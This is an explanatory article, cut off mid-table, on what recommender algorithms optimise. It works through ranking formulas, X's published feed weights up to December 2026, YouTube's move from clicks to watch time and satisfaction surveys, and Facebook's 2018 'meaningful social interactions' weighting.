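# What recommender algorithms are designed to optimise: engagement, prediction or shaping user behaviour

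## What is a recommender system, and what does it mean to say that it optimises something?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social media feed, articles on a news site, videos on a streaming service's home page, products in an online shop or songs in a playlist. Unlike a search engine, it works without a query. A large platform runs many such systems at once, with separate ones for the main feed, notifications, suggested accounts and advertisements. The practical justification for them is that there are more items than a user can look through. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), some of them Instagram staff, report in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that before Instagram ranked its feed, people missed 70 per cent of the posts in it, including almost half of those from their close connections.

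Writers disagree about what the ordering is for. Some say feeds maximise engagement (the user actions that a platform records, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and time spent), others that they exist to predict people, and others that they change people's behaviour and tastes. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to the word "optimise", which can refer to at least four different things inside the same company.

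Online shops ran the first large recommender systems. Amazon launched one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, both using versions of "customers who bought this also bought that". In 2006 Netflix released 100 million star ratings from half a million users and offered a million dollars for the most accurate method of predicting such ratings. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) writes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that social networks adopted the technique about a decade later than shops. Facebook's engineers set the numbers in its 2010 formula by hand, and until 2016 Twitter kept a nearly chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. By then recommender systems had moved from predicting ratings to predicting behaviour, because few people rate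 what they see, but everyone who scrolls produces data on clicks and viewing time. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than on thumbs-up because they had orders of magnitude more data on completed views.

### One feed request, step by step

X (2026), the network formerly called Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, so we can follow one request from start to finish. When a woman opens the app, the software fetches her recent history (what she liked, replied to and reposted) and the list of accounts she follows. It then narrows everything on the platform to a set of posts small enough to score, a step called candidate retrieval. The candidates include recent posts by accounts she follows and posts by accounts she doesn't follow. To find the second kind, one neural network turns her history into a list of numbers, another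 does the same for every post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match hers.

Retrieval has to be fast, but it can be rough. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) says it typically yields about 500 items from a pool of potentially millions. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), written partly by staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, gives a range from a few hundred to a few thousand. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) already described the division between a retrieval stage that needs little computation and a ranking stage that needs much more as "classic".

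Filters then remove posts that the woman wrote or has already seen, along with duplicates, old posts, posts from people she has blocked and posts containing words she has muted. For each post that remains, a larger neural network estimates how likely she is to take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the ranking score, which determines the order of the feed.

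The network scores each post separately, so a person who often likes one author's posts could get a feed full of them. To prevent this, the code lowers the scores of repeat appearances by the same author. It also adjusts the scores of posts by strangers. Then it sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and runs a last check for deleted posts, spam and violent content. A separate module inserts the advertisements. Other platforms differ in detail, but Thorburn and colleagues found the same basic structure in public material about Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok.

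### The scoring formula

The central step fits on one line:

score(user, item) = Σ weight(action) × P(action | user, item)

The user is the person who opened the app, and the item is one candidate. P(action | user, item) is the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that this user will take this action if the platform shows her this item; the vertical bar means "given". The weight is how much the platform counts the action, and it is positive for a like or a share and negative for a block or a report. Σ means that the software multiplies the weight by the probability for each action and adds up the results.

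Machine-learning models estimate the probabilities. People at the company usually choose the weights, though Thorburn and colleagues note that Google and LinkedIn have also used algorithms to search for weights that improve some broader measure, such as whether users keep coming back. Which predictions get a weight depends on the product. According to *The Layout Is the Model* (2025), a games service may rank by expected playing time or purchases, while a feed combines predictions of clicks, viewing time, thumbs-up and quality.

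Real formulas are longer than this one and include terms that don't predict user actions, such as a penalty for probable spam. Thorburn and colleagues state that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". The probabilities are mostly small. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at below 1 per cent on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. Ranking therefore largely involves comparing small probabilities, and it works better across millions of users than for any one of them.

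Engagement is also a stand-in. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour in the normal course of use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Narayanan explains that platforms need a stand-in because a company may want revenue or contented users, but nobody has a good way to measure what a single post in a feed contributes to either. Clicks and likes, by contrast, can be measured within seconds for every post.

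### Four things that "optimise" can mean

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, points out that "platforms maximize X" can mean several things. X may be a company-wide goal, such as revenue or daily users. It may be a result in an experiment, measured either in the one or two weeks of testing before a launch or over six to twelve months against users who never received the new features. Or it may be a term in the ranking formula. X may also be the error that a model is trained to reduce, a level below the formula that the paper's list leaves out.

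While a model learns, engineers compare its predictions with what users did and adjust it to reduce the error, called the **training loss**. For a yes-or-no action, a common measure of this loss is −log(p) if the user acted and −log(1 − p) if the user did not, where p is the probability that the model gave. When p is 0.3, the loss is about 1.20 if the user clicked and 0.36 if not. The average loss over many cases is lowest when the predicted probability equals the real frequency of the action. This measure does not reward clicks as such. The lowest achievable average is about 0.61 for items that three people in ten click on and about 0.008 for items that one person in a thousand clicks on, so a company that cared only about low loss could achieve it by showing items that people almost never click on. Pinterest's current system has a training target of this type. *UniPinRec* (2026) describes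 a model that learns to fill in user actions that engineers have hidden from it, treating each type of action separately.

In some designs the training target already includes the platform's priorities. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, describes systems in which the platform first assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour and then trains a network to predict that value directly. People still choose how much each behaviour counts, but that choice is now built into the training data.

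The software uses its predictions to calculate a **ranking score**, which it then uses to pick items. According to Thorburn and colleagues, when engineers speak of "optimizing for engagement", they mean that the scoring formula contains engagement terms. A feed sorted by this score is roughly sorted by predicted engagement, though the formula's other terms and later corrections also affect the order.

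**Launch metrics.** Companies constantly change their formulas and decide which changes to keep by running A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to one of two versions of a product. The launch metric is the outcome they use to decide, such as time spent or retention (how many people return). Covington and Adams wrote that YouTube's ranking objective was "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results". People make the decision, often by bargaining. Stray and colleagues describe teams that negotiate over whether a gain on one metric justifies a loss on another, and that limit how far later changes may lower a metric.

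This level is often confused with the ranking score, and the word "engagement" is used for both a click on a post and a habit of coming back. Kainth (2026), in *Embedded Ethics*, a machine-learning lecture at the University of Toronto, calls engagement a business term that companies use to evaluate changes, and says that no algorithm optimises it directly, as far as Kainth knows. This seems to contradict Thorburn and colleagues, but one of Kainth's examples of engagement is the share of active Gmail users who visit on five or more days a week, which Cunningham and colleagues would call retention.

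**Business goal.** Most large social platforms depend on advertising revenue. Moehring and colleagues explain that people who spend more time on a platform see more advertisements and leave more data for targeting them. However, the formula that ranks the feed need not include revenue. Stray and colleagues note that platforms often use separate recommenders, with different objectives, for posts and advertisements, and that a subscription service needs renewals instead. Where revenue does directly affect the order of items, it may do so only at a late stage. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists monetisation among the aims of re-ranking, which follows the main scoring.

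Arcamona and colleagues reject the inference that Instagram, because it earns money from advertising, ranks content to keep people there for as long as possible. They write that its goal is to create value for users, which it judges partly through surveys. This account comes from the company's side, and outsiders have had little evidence to test it against. Moehring and colleagues reviewed the disclosures that European law requires and found no platform that named the metrics it uses to judge its ranking teams.

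The four levels can diverge, as an invented example shows. A video platform can recommend one video to a man who has been watching cooking videos. It could show him a twelve-minute lesson on sharpening knives or a short clip called "She ate this every day for a year". The formula counts two actions, clicking and watching to the end.

| Video | P(click) | P(finish) | Score with weights 1 and 3 | Score with weights 1 and 6 |
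|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife lesson | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| "She ate this" clip | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

With a weight of 1 for clicks and 3 for finishing, the clip ranks higher. The training loss measures only how accurate the model's predictions of 0.30 and 0.10 are, so it gives no reason to prefer either video. The team then tests a weight of 6 for finishing, and the lesson ranks higher. After two weeks, users in the test group have clicked less but opened the app on more days. Days of use is the launch metric, so the team wants to keep the change. The advertising department objects because revenue fell by 1 per cent. The platform runs an advertisement before every video, and these users started fewer videos. Revenue might rise next year if the extra visits last, but a two-week test is too short to show whether it will. In a similar real case reported by Narayanan, Facebook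 found that more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

### Goals and effects

A recommender's goal, as used here, is what people or a training procedure adjust the system to achieve, while its effects are whatever happens once it runs. A recommender can therefore change behaviour even if nobody built it to do so.

Narayanan describes complaints from some Netflix users that the service seemed to choose film thumbnails by race. Black users, for instance, saw a thumbnail with two minor characters who were Black. Netflix answered that it does not ask for anyone's race. Both the complaint and the answer can be true, because viewing habits differ somewhat between groups, and software that chooses thumbnails based on viewing habits can reproduce a racial category that no one put into it.

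Some effects of a recommender system fall between intention and side effect. Suppose a team keeps every change that raises daily visits, and some of these changes work by making the app habit-forming. Nobody wrote "form habits" into the code or the plan, but those changes passed their tests because they formed habits. A/B tests miss other effects altogether. They measure differences between two groups of users, so they cannot detect damage that affects everyone equally, such as damage to democratic debate.

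### Short and long horizons

Whether changing users could raise the software's own score depends on how much future behaviour the score includes. A myopic system scores each recommendation only by its immediate result, while a long-horizon system also includes the results of many later interactions. If r₀ is the immediate engagement, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the engagement with later recommendations, a myopic system maximises r₀ and a long-horizon system maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less.

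Engineers who want a long-horizon system usually use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The software tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward. The reward is often a sum over time. Contextual bandits, a simpler relative that platforms use to automate some A/B testing, also learn by trial and reward, but their standard form counts only the immediate result.

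On the invented video platform, a myopic system with the original weights shows the clip. A long-horizon system might show the knife lesson, if people who watch lessons come back more often. It might also favour a video that gives the man a taste for something the platform has plenty of, because his later viewing would count towards the value of the first recommendation. Recommendations cause a preference shift when they change what a user likes or chooses. A myopic system's recommendations can also cause such a shift, but it adds nothing to the system's score.

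X's formula is myopic in form, since each of its probabilities concerns a response to the post at hand. The people who set the weights can still take a longer view by looking for weights that bring users back months later. Cunningham and colleagues describe finding such weights as a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution, because experiments have to be numerous, large and long, and records of ordinary use mix up the feed's influence with differences between users.

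### Three answers

According to the engagement view, recommender systems exist to increase users' recorded activity, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Its supporters point to the ranking formulas and to the metrics companies use to judge product teams, and they say advertising revenue explains both.

The prediction view starts from the machine learning, in which engineers train a model to predict what people will do. In its narrow form, the view just describes the training loss. A broader version, familiar from writing on surveillance capitalism, is that these predictions are the real product and advertisers are the customers.

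The shaping view holds that recommender systems change what people do or like, and that someone or something benefits from the change. On this view, systems score better on their metrics when users' tastes move towards what the platform offers, or when users' reactions become easier to predict. Some proponents mean that companies deliberately aim for this. Others mean that a learning system could arrive at it as a strategy without anyone intending it, or only that it is an effect of using these systems.

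## What does X's published ranking code reward?

X is a good test of the engagement view because in August 2026 it published its ranking formula with the weights it actually uses. The formula gives higher scores to posts that X's model predicts a user will share, reply to or quote, and much lower scores to posts the user seems likely to mute or report. The weights are easy to misread, and a wrong interpretation spread within a day of their release.

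### From the Twitter code to the August 2026 release

Twitter first published ranking code in the spring of 2023, about five months after Elon Musk bought the company. The weights were in an accompanying file, which the software vendor PostEverywhere reproduces. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then responded to counted 75, by far the largest positive weight. Negative feedback counted −74 and a report −369. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an early analysis from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, put a reply at 27 reposts rather than 13.5. The file may have changed in between, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted an update soon after the release. CSMaP also noted that the code lacked key parameters, the list of inputs and the data, so nobody outside the company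 could run it.

That system had hundreds of hand-designed inputs and many separate services, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. By 2026 X had replaced most of it with one large neural network. On 10 January Musk promised to publish the new code within a week and to repeat this every four weeks. X released it on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The release included the formula and the fifteen predicted actions in it, but not the weights. In the next major release, almost four months later on 15 May, X added a small version of the model that anyone could run and code for classifying posts and placing advertisements, but still left out the weights.

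In July Musk promised to publish all of X's code once staff had checked it for security holes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. On 13 August X published the working weights, the code it uses to train and run the model, and much of its filtering system. The fullest news account is Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, on a Russian security site.

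### What Phoenix predicts

X's network, Phoenix, is a transformer, the design behind large language models. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released. Phoenix uses the sequence of a user's past actions to predict what she would do with a candidate post, much as a language model uses a sequence of words to predict the next one.

The January code listed fifteen predictions per post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty. They include whether the user will copy the link, open it, follow the author or send the post to someone privately. Some are quantities rather than probabilities, such as how many seconds she will spend looking at the post.

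Because Phoenix scores each post separately, X can reuse the scores. After a feed request, the software saves up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. A user who refreshes within that time may get a feed drawn from those posts.

X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". A feature is an input to the model, such as a measure of how close two accounts are. Phoenix now derives this kind of information from the user's history. The claim doesn't cover the weights, which X still supplies as a list of numbers in a configuration file.

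### The weights of August 2026

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Viewing time, per second | 0.004 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
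| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will take an action, according to an explanation that X's developers added to the code on 14 August and that Antipov summarises. The number of likes or reports a post has already received is not part of the calculation. People soon divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Malk's *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, published on the day of the release, also misread the weights when it warned that a single report could destroy a post.

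The developers also explained that reports have such a large weight because a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a small weight would never affect the order of posts. If a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a thousandth of that chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.025 to the score and the report term subtracts 0.0117, which is less than half as much.

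Actual reports still matter because Phoenix learns from them. According to the comments in the code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts only if the person saw the post in the home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still affect the model's training or X's moderation, so the formula alone doesn't prove that they are harmless.

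This example uses invented probabilities to show how the formula works. Post A is a photograph of a heron, and Post B reads "Milk goes in before the tea. Prove me wrong."

| Action | Weight | Probability, A | Adds to A | Probability, B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.03 | 0.0150 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.0200 | 0.03 | 0.1500 |
| Quote | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0250 |
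| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.0216 | 0.001 | −0.0432 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | −0.0117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.068** | | **0.135** |

X predicts that out of a thousand users like this one, 100 would like the heron post and 30 would like the tea post. The tea post still scores twice as high, almost entirely because of predicted replies, even though the user is twice as likely to mark it "not interested". The formula uses the same term for all replies, whether they are thanks, jokes or insults.

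Each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it, according to a comment above the weights in the code, which Foreground Digital (2026) points out in *X published the real rules of reach*. A copied link has a high weight partly because few people copy links. In the example, the heron gets 0.02 from copied links and 0.05 from likes, even though a copied link has forty times the weight of a like. The weights alone therefore don't establish that Phoenix is mainly focused on driving shares, as the trade publication Social Media Today concluded from them. Similarly, a mute counts almost twice as heavily against a post as a block, but this may just be because mutes are rarer.

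How much an action affects the order of posts also depends on how much its probability varies between candidates. If a user were equally likely to like every post, the like term would not affect the order, whatever its weight. X has not published typical probabilities, apart from the remark about reports, so outsiders can't tell from the table whether likes or copied links affect the order of an average feed more.

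Viewing time is the hardest term to judge. Its weight of 0.004 is multiplied by the predicted number of seconds, so 17 seconds would add 0.068. That equals the heron's entire score in the example, which excludes viewing time. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the model may rescale its estimate of seconds before the code multiplies it, so this arithmetic may overstate the effect.

### Adjustments after the sum

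*A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists, in order, the five adjustments the code then makes to the weighted sum. Posts with a negative sum go into a narrow band just above zero, where they keep their order but rank below all other posts. Next, the code may lift one little-seen post to about fifteenth or sixteenth place. In August, a post qualified only if it had fewer than 1,000 views and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. Without this step, a new account might never get the reactions that Phoenix could use to learn who likes the account's posts.

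The code then reduces the scores of repeated authors' posts. It multiplies each post's score by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of higher-ranked posts by the same author. An author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third about 44 per cent, and none falls below 25 per cent. The code also cuts scores by 25 per cent for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow, so only original posts from followed accounts avoid this cut. Finally, among roughly the top 150 posts, it penalises those that resemble each other to increase variety.

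These corrections don't show that X has an aim other than engagement. A feed with eight posts in a row by one person might get more replies at first but fewer visits later, so the repeat-author rule could increase engagement in the long run. X hasn't published the tests that would settle this.

The final filter for spam and violent content can hide a post or put a warning in front of it. Twenty-six of its rules apply only when the user doesn't follow the author, so a post flagged by a spam classifier can stay visible to the author's followers while disappearing from everyone else's feed. After ranking, the module that inserts advertisements also reorders posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable material. Advertising affects the order of ordinary posts only at this stage, and the score has no revenue term.

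### The reply bonus and the problem of angry replies

X has given a reason for one of the numbers. When a user and an author follow each other, the code adds 15 to the weight of 5 for replies to the author's original posts, making it 20. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the change on 18 August 2026 in a post responding to a study of X users' values by Ziv Epstein and colleagues. The post appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Bier wrote that the model's reply predictions had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to make readers angry. People replied angrily to such posts, and the system then showed them more.

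Bier called the change a "15x boost", but the code adds 15 to 5, which quadruples the weight. He also said that it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data for this in the post, and the Engadget writer saw no such improvement in their own feed. His account of the cause is more useful, because it is an admission from inside the company that rewarding predicted replies had filled feeds with material that made people angry.

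In the example, suppose the heron's photographer and the user follow each other, while the tea post comes from a stranger. The bonus raises the heron post's score from 0.068 to 0.128, and the discount for strangers lowers the tea post's from 0.135 to 0.101, so the heron post now ranks higher. If the user follows the photographer but the photographer doesn't follow her back, the heron post stays at 0.068 and ranks below the tea post. X left the weight on replies to strangers at 5, so the change works by giving provocative posts stronger competition from friends' posts.

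### Changes up to December 2026

X has kept adjusting the weights. By early December the weight for a like had risen to about 0.708, and that for a click had fallen from 0.4 to 0.274. The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. The first two steps increased the penalty by exactly 10 per cent and the last by 5 per cent, so engineers seem to have been making small changes and watching the results. Relative to the weight for a like, however, the penalty shrank from 86 times to 79 times. The weights for copied links, mutes, blocks and reports were the same as in August. X also extended its help for little-seen posts to accounts with up to 50,000 followers, and it now offers those posts only to people who read the language they are in.

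A more fundamental change concerns posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X created labels for these posts in November, and its automated spam check, which uses Grok, applies them. Since early December, the software has looked up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts whenever it builds a feed. X says that when a post has the reply label, predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post". But the public code doesn't include the final switch that turns this rule on, so outsiders can't confirm that it is in force.

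If it is, writing "Prove me wrong" could lower a post's score. With the December weights for likes and "not interested", and the other weights unchanged, the heron post scores 0.083 and the tea post 0.129. With the label, the tea post loses the 0.15 it gets from replies and drops to −0.02. The rule lets X discount some replies without knowing what the people replying feel. But it depends on how the author writes, so a post that enrages people without asking for a response could escape it.

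### "Unregretted user-seconds"

In January 2025 Musk wrote on X that the company's goal was to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", meaning time on X that people don't later wish they had spent differently. He added that too much negative material was increasing the time people spent on X without increasing their unregretted time.

The published formula includes viewing time in seconds but no estimate of whether users will regret that time. The closest terms are for the four negative actions, such as muting or reporting someone, which users generally take while the post is in front of them. If a user argues for forty minutes and later wishes she had gone to bed, her activity still consists only of replies and viewing time, which both have positive weights, unless she also took one of the negative actions.

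A survey that asked people about their time on X could help detect regret. The August code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for a survey, but none of the twenty weights that Foreground Digital lists is for a survey answer. X could still be using surveys as a launch metric, to choose between sets of weights. Regret would then influence the formula, but the ranking code wouldn't show it.

In October 2026 Musk said that X was building models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. The December code gives a weight of 0.385 to opening a post and staying at least ten seconds. It also has a term for finishing a video, but the weight is currently zero.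 Such terms measure attention better than likes do, and they may favour a long, informative post over a short, provocative one, but they would also favour a long post that people read to the end because it angers them.

### What the code cannot show

The August release lets anyone calculate a score from a set of probabilities, but nobody outside X can obtain those probabilities for a real user and a real post. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists the omissions, including Phoenix's trained parameters, the instructions for the classifiers, the advertising auction and the way X assembles a user's history of actions. X supplied synthetic data for experiments, but not the records from which the live model learns.

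These gaps make it harder to check the accusation that Musk has increased his own reach and that of accounts with similar views. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that publishing part of the code can bring clarity, partly because the Grok model's role in choosing posts is unclear. A preference for certain accounts could come from Phoenix's training data or from a classifier whose instructions are secret, so it might not be visible in the published code.

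There is also no single live formula. Antipov notes that some settings depend on a user's experimental group, so two people may get feeds built with different numbers on the same day. X doesn't publish the results of these experiments, which leaves its choice of weights mostly unexplained. Bier has said why a friend's post gets a bonus for replies, but we don't know what X was trying to improve when it settled on a weight of 20 for a copied link. It might have been daily visits, sign-ups by people who received the links, or answers to a survey.

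It remains unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. In July Musk said he would invite outside reviewers to verify that the live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). They would need access to X's servers, since the repository alone can't show what X is running. A pilot tool called Under the Hood offers a much smaller check by giving some account holders a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month. Researchers can also test the live feed directly, as Gauthier and colleagues did when they randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological version.

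## What have Facebook, YouTube and TikTok told their ranking systems to maximise?

Unlike X, these three platforms have not published their ranking code with its weights. Outsiders rely on company statements, papers by the companies' engineers and documents that employees leaked. These sources show when most of the big changes of objective happened and, for Facebook, what the weights were.

### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

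When YouTube started building its recommender in 2008, it put the most popular videos on a single "Trending" page, which few people used. It then developed suggestions designed to get views, so they favoured videos with titles and thumbnails that attracted clicks. In YouTube's example, someone looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match.

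On 15 March 2012, according to Business Insider, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in what it suggested. It extended the change to search in October, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. In a post that August, YouTube said that rewarding clicks had encouraged misleading videos, such as those with "cleavage thumbnails". It also gave commercial reasons. People were watching over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day, so the company had "a lot of growing to do". More viewing would also bring video makers more revenue. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier.

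Views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Just as many people visited the site, and by May average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Other changes during that year may have contributed to the rise, but the sudden drop in views must be largely due to the switch.

YouTube counted watch time across a whole visit, including videos people watched after the suggested one. Some creators misunderstood this and shortened their videos so that more people would finish them, or lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire.

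### How the 2016 model predicted watch time

A model that predicts whether someone will click doesn't normally produce a number of seconds. Covington and Adams obtained one by changing how much each training example counted. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of an event, meaning the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. A recommendation that the viewer ignored counted once. A recommendation that she clicked on counted in proportion to the time she then spent watching, so 600 seconds of viewing counted 600 times. The odds that the model learns are then:

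learned odds = total watch time ÷ (N − k)

Here N is the number of times YouTube showed the video and k is the number of clicks. The average watch time per showing is the total watch time divided by N. If few people click, N − k is close to N, so the odds are close to the average watch time.

To see how this affects a ranking, suppose YouTube shows the knife lesson and the "She ate this" clip from the earlier example 1,000 times each.

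| Video | Clicks | Average viewing per click | Total viewing | Learned odds | True average per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife lesson | 100 | 600 s | 60,000 s | 60,000 ÷ 900 = 66.7 | 60 s |
| "She ate this" clip | 300 | 40 s | 12,000 s | 12,000 ÷ 700 = 17.1 | 12 s |

The clip ranks first by clicks, but the lesson ranks far ahead by expected watch time. The method overestimates expected watch time for both videos, by 11 per cent for the lesson and 43 per cent for the clip, because these invented click rates are high. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post by srome, tests the method on simulated data. When one recommendation in a thousand led to a click, the estimate and the true average were both about 0.058. When half of them did, the estimate was 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3. Real click rates are usually low enough for the method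 to work.

Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes YouTube's engineers as saying that the ranking objective was generally "a simple function of expected watch time" per impression, meaning each time a video is shown to someone. They measured it per impression because a person might well enjoy a video but ignore it on the home page if the thumbnail is dull.

YouTube's priority was therefore already in the training data, though only sorting by the resulting estimates put longer viewing first.

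### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube later stopped assuming that all viewing time is good. In its explanation of the system, the company's head of recommendations admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube (2019) wrote in January that it had responded to complaints about clickbait "a few years ago" by focusing on satisfaction instead of views. It measured satisfaction with likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent".

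YouTube's surveys ask people to give a video they have watched one to five stars. YouTube counts only time spent on videos that get four or five stars as "valued watchtime". People don't rate everything they watch, so engineers train a model to predict the missing ratings. They keep some real ratings out of the training data and use them to check the predictions. The ranking therefore takes stated preferences into account, but for most videos it uses a predicted rating.

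It is unclear when YouTube began to give satisfaction much weight in ranking. The 2016 paper still describes ranking by expected watch time, so YouTube may have added the survey predictions later, or they may have played only a small part at first. In April 2019, Fortune reported on new internal metrics for the quality of watch time. YouTube declined to comment on them and did not say whether it had abandoned the old metric.

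By 2019, YouTube's engineers had built a ranker with several objectives, which Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) describe in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*. Wikibase Personal data's *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* quotes their reasoning that no single behaviour, such as clicking, rating or commenting, reflects "true user utility". The system therefore estimates each behaviour and combines the estimates into one score. charleslow's *Zhao 2019*, a set of notes on the paper, explains that some of these behaviours, such as clicks and viewing time, concern engagement, and others concern satisfaction.

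These objectives can conflict, since a video may get many clicks and poor ratings. The ranker contains several small networks, called experts, that all process the same information. For each behaviour, it learns how much to rely on each expert, so related predictions can share experts and others can use different ones. The engineers also corrected for position, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, and a model trained on raw clicks would partly learn to repeat its own earlier rankings.

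Zhao, Wei and Heldt (2024) automated the next step, combining the predictions. They write that most earlier work had tuned the settings of a hand-designed formula. Their Learned Ranking Function takes predictions of short-term behaviour and learns to put together a whole list of videos for "long-term user satisfaction". It also includes a method for keeping the trade-offs between objectives stable. YouTube deployed it after live experiments. People still have to decide what counts as long-term satisfaction and which trade-offs are acceptable.

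### YouTube's current description

By September 2026, Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, was describing the objective as long-term user value, which the company judges by whether people return and feel that the platform gave them something of value. PPC Land quotes him as saying that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value" and that YouTube doesn't want to assume "that all time is valuable". This fits the 2024 paper, but neither source gives the weights or shows how YouTube chooses between satisfaction and visits when they conflict.

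YouTube also says its system "doesn't follow a set formula", because a signal's importance depends on the viewer. If someone shares every video she watches, including those she gives one star, the system gives her shares little weight. But YouTube's engineers describe a scoring rule in their papers. Both descriptions can be true, because one rule can give different results for people with different habits. Still, the company's wording makes it easy to forget that its staff chose the rule.

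For news and information, YouTube overrides viewers' satisfaction. A person may give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube doesn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators rate such videos, a classifier learns from their ratings, and the software demotes whatever the classifier labels "borderline". After YouTube introduced this in 2019, Americans' watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 per cent. An earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. YouTube gives only the result of that test, but if the figure is right, demoting sensational material doesn't always reduce engagement.

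### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

On 11 January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts from friends and family over posts from publishers and brands, as Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, described the feed as becoming "less about consuming media in isolation" in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

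Facebook also had a less publicised reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes it using internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had all declined during 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. They never worked out why the numbers had dropped, but they suspected that professionally made videos were crowding out posts by ordinary people. In a training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" and then gave the business case: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

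Facebook called the new objective meaningful social interactions, or MSI. It built the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note from December 2017 that CNN obtained. The note's writer asked how anyone could use rigorous research to set the weights for likes and comments in so little time. A Facebook spokeswoman answered that a "significant amount" of research lay behind MSI, that the company had tested several versions, and that it had already been using likes, comments and shares to rank posts.

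| Interaction | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
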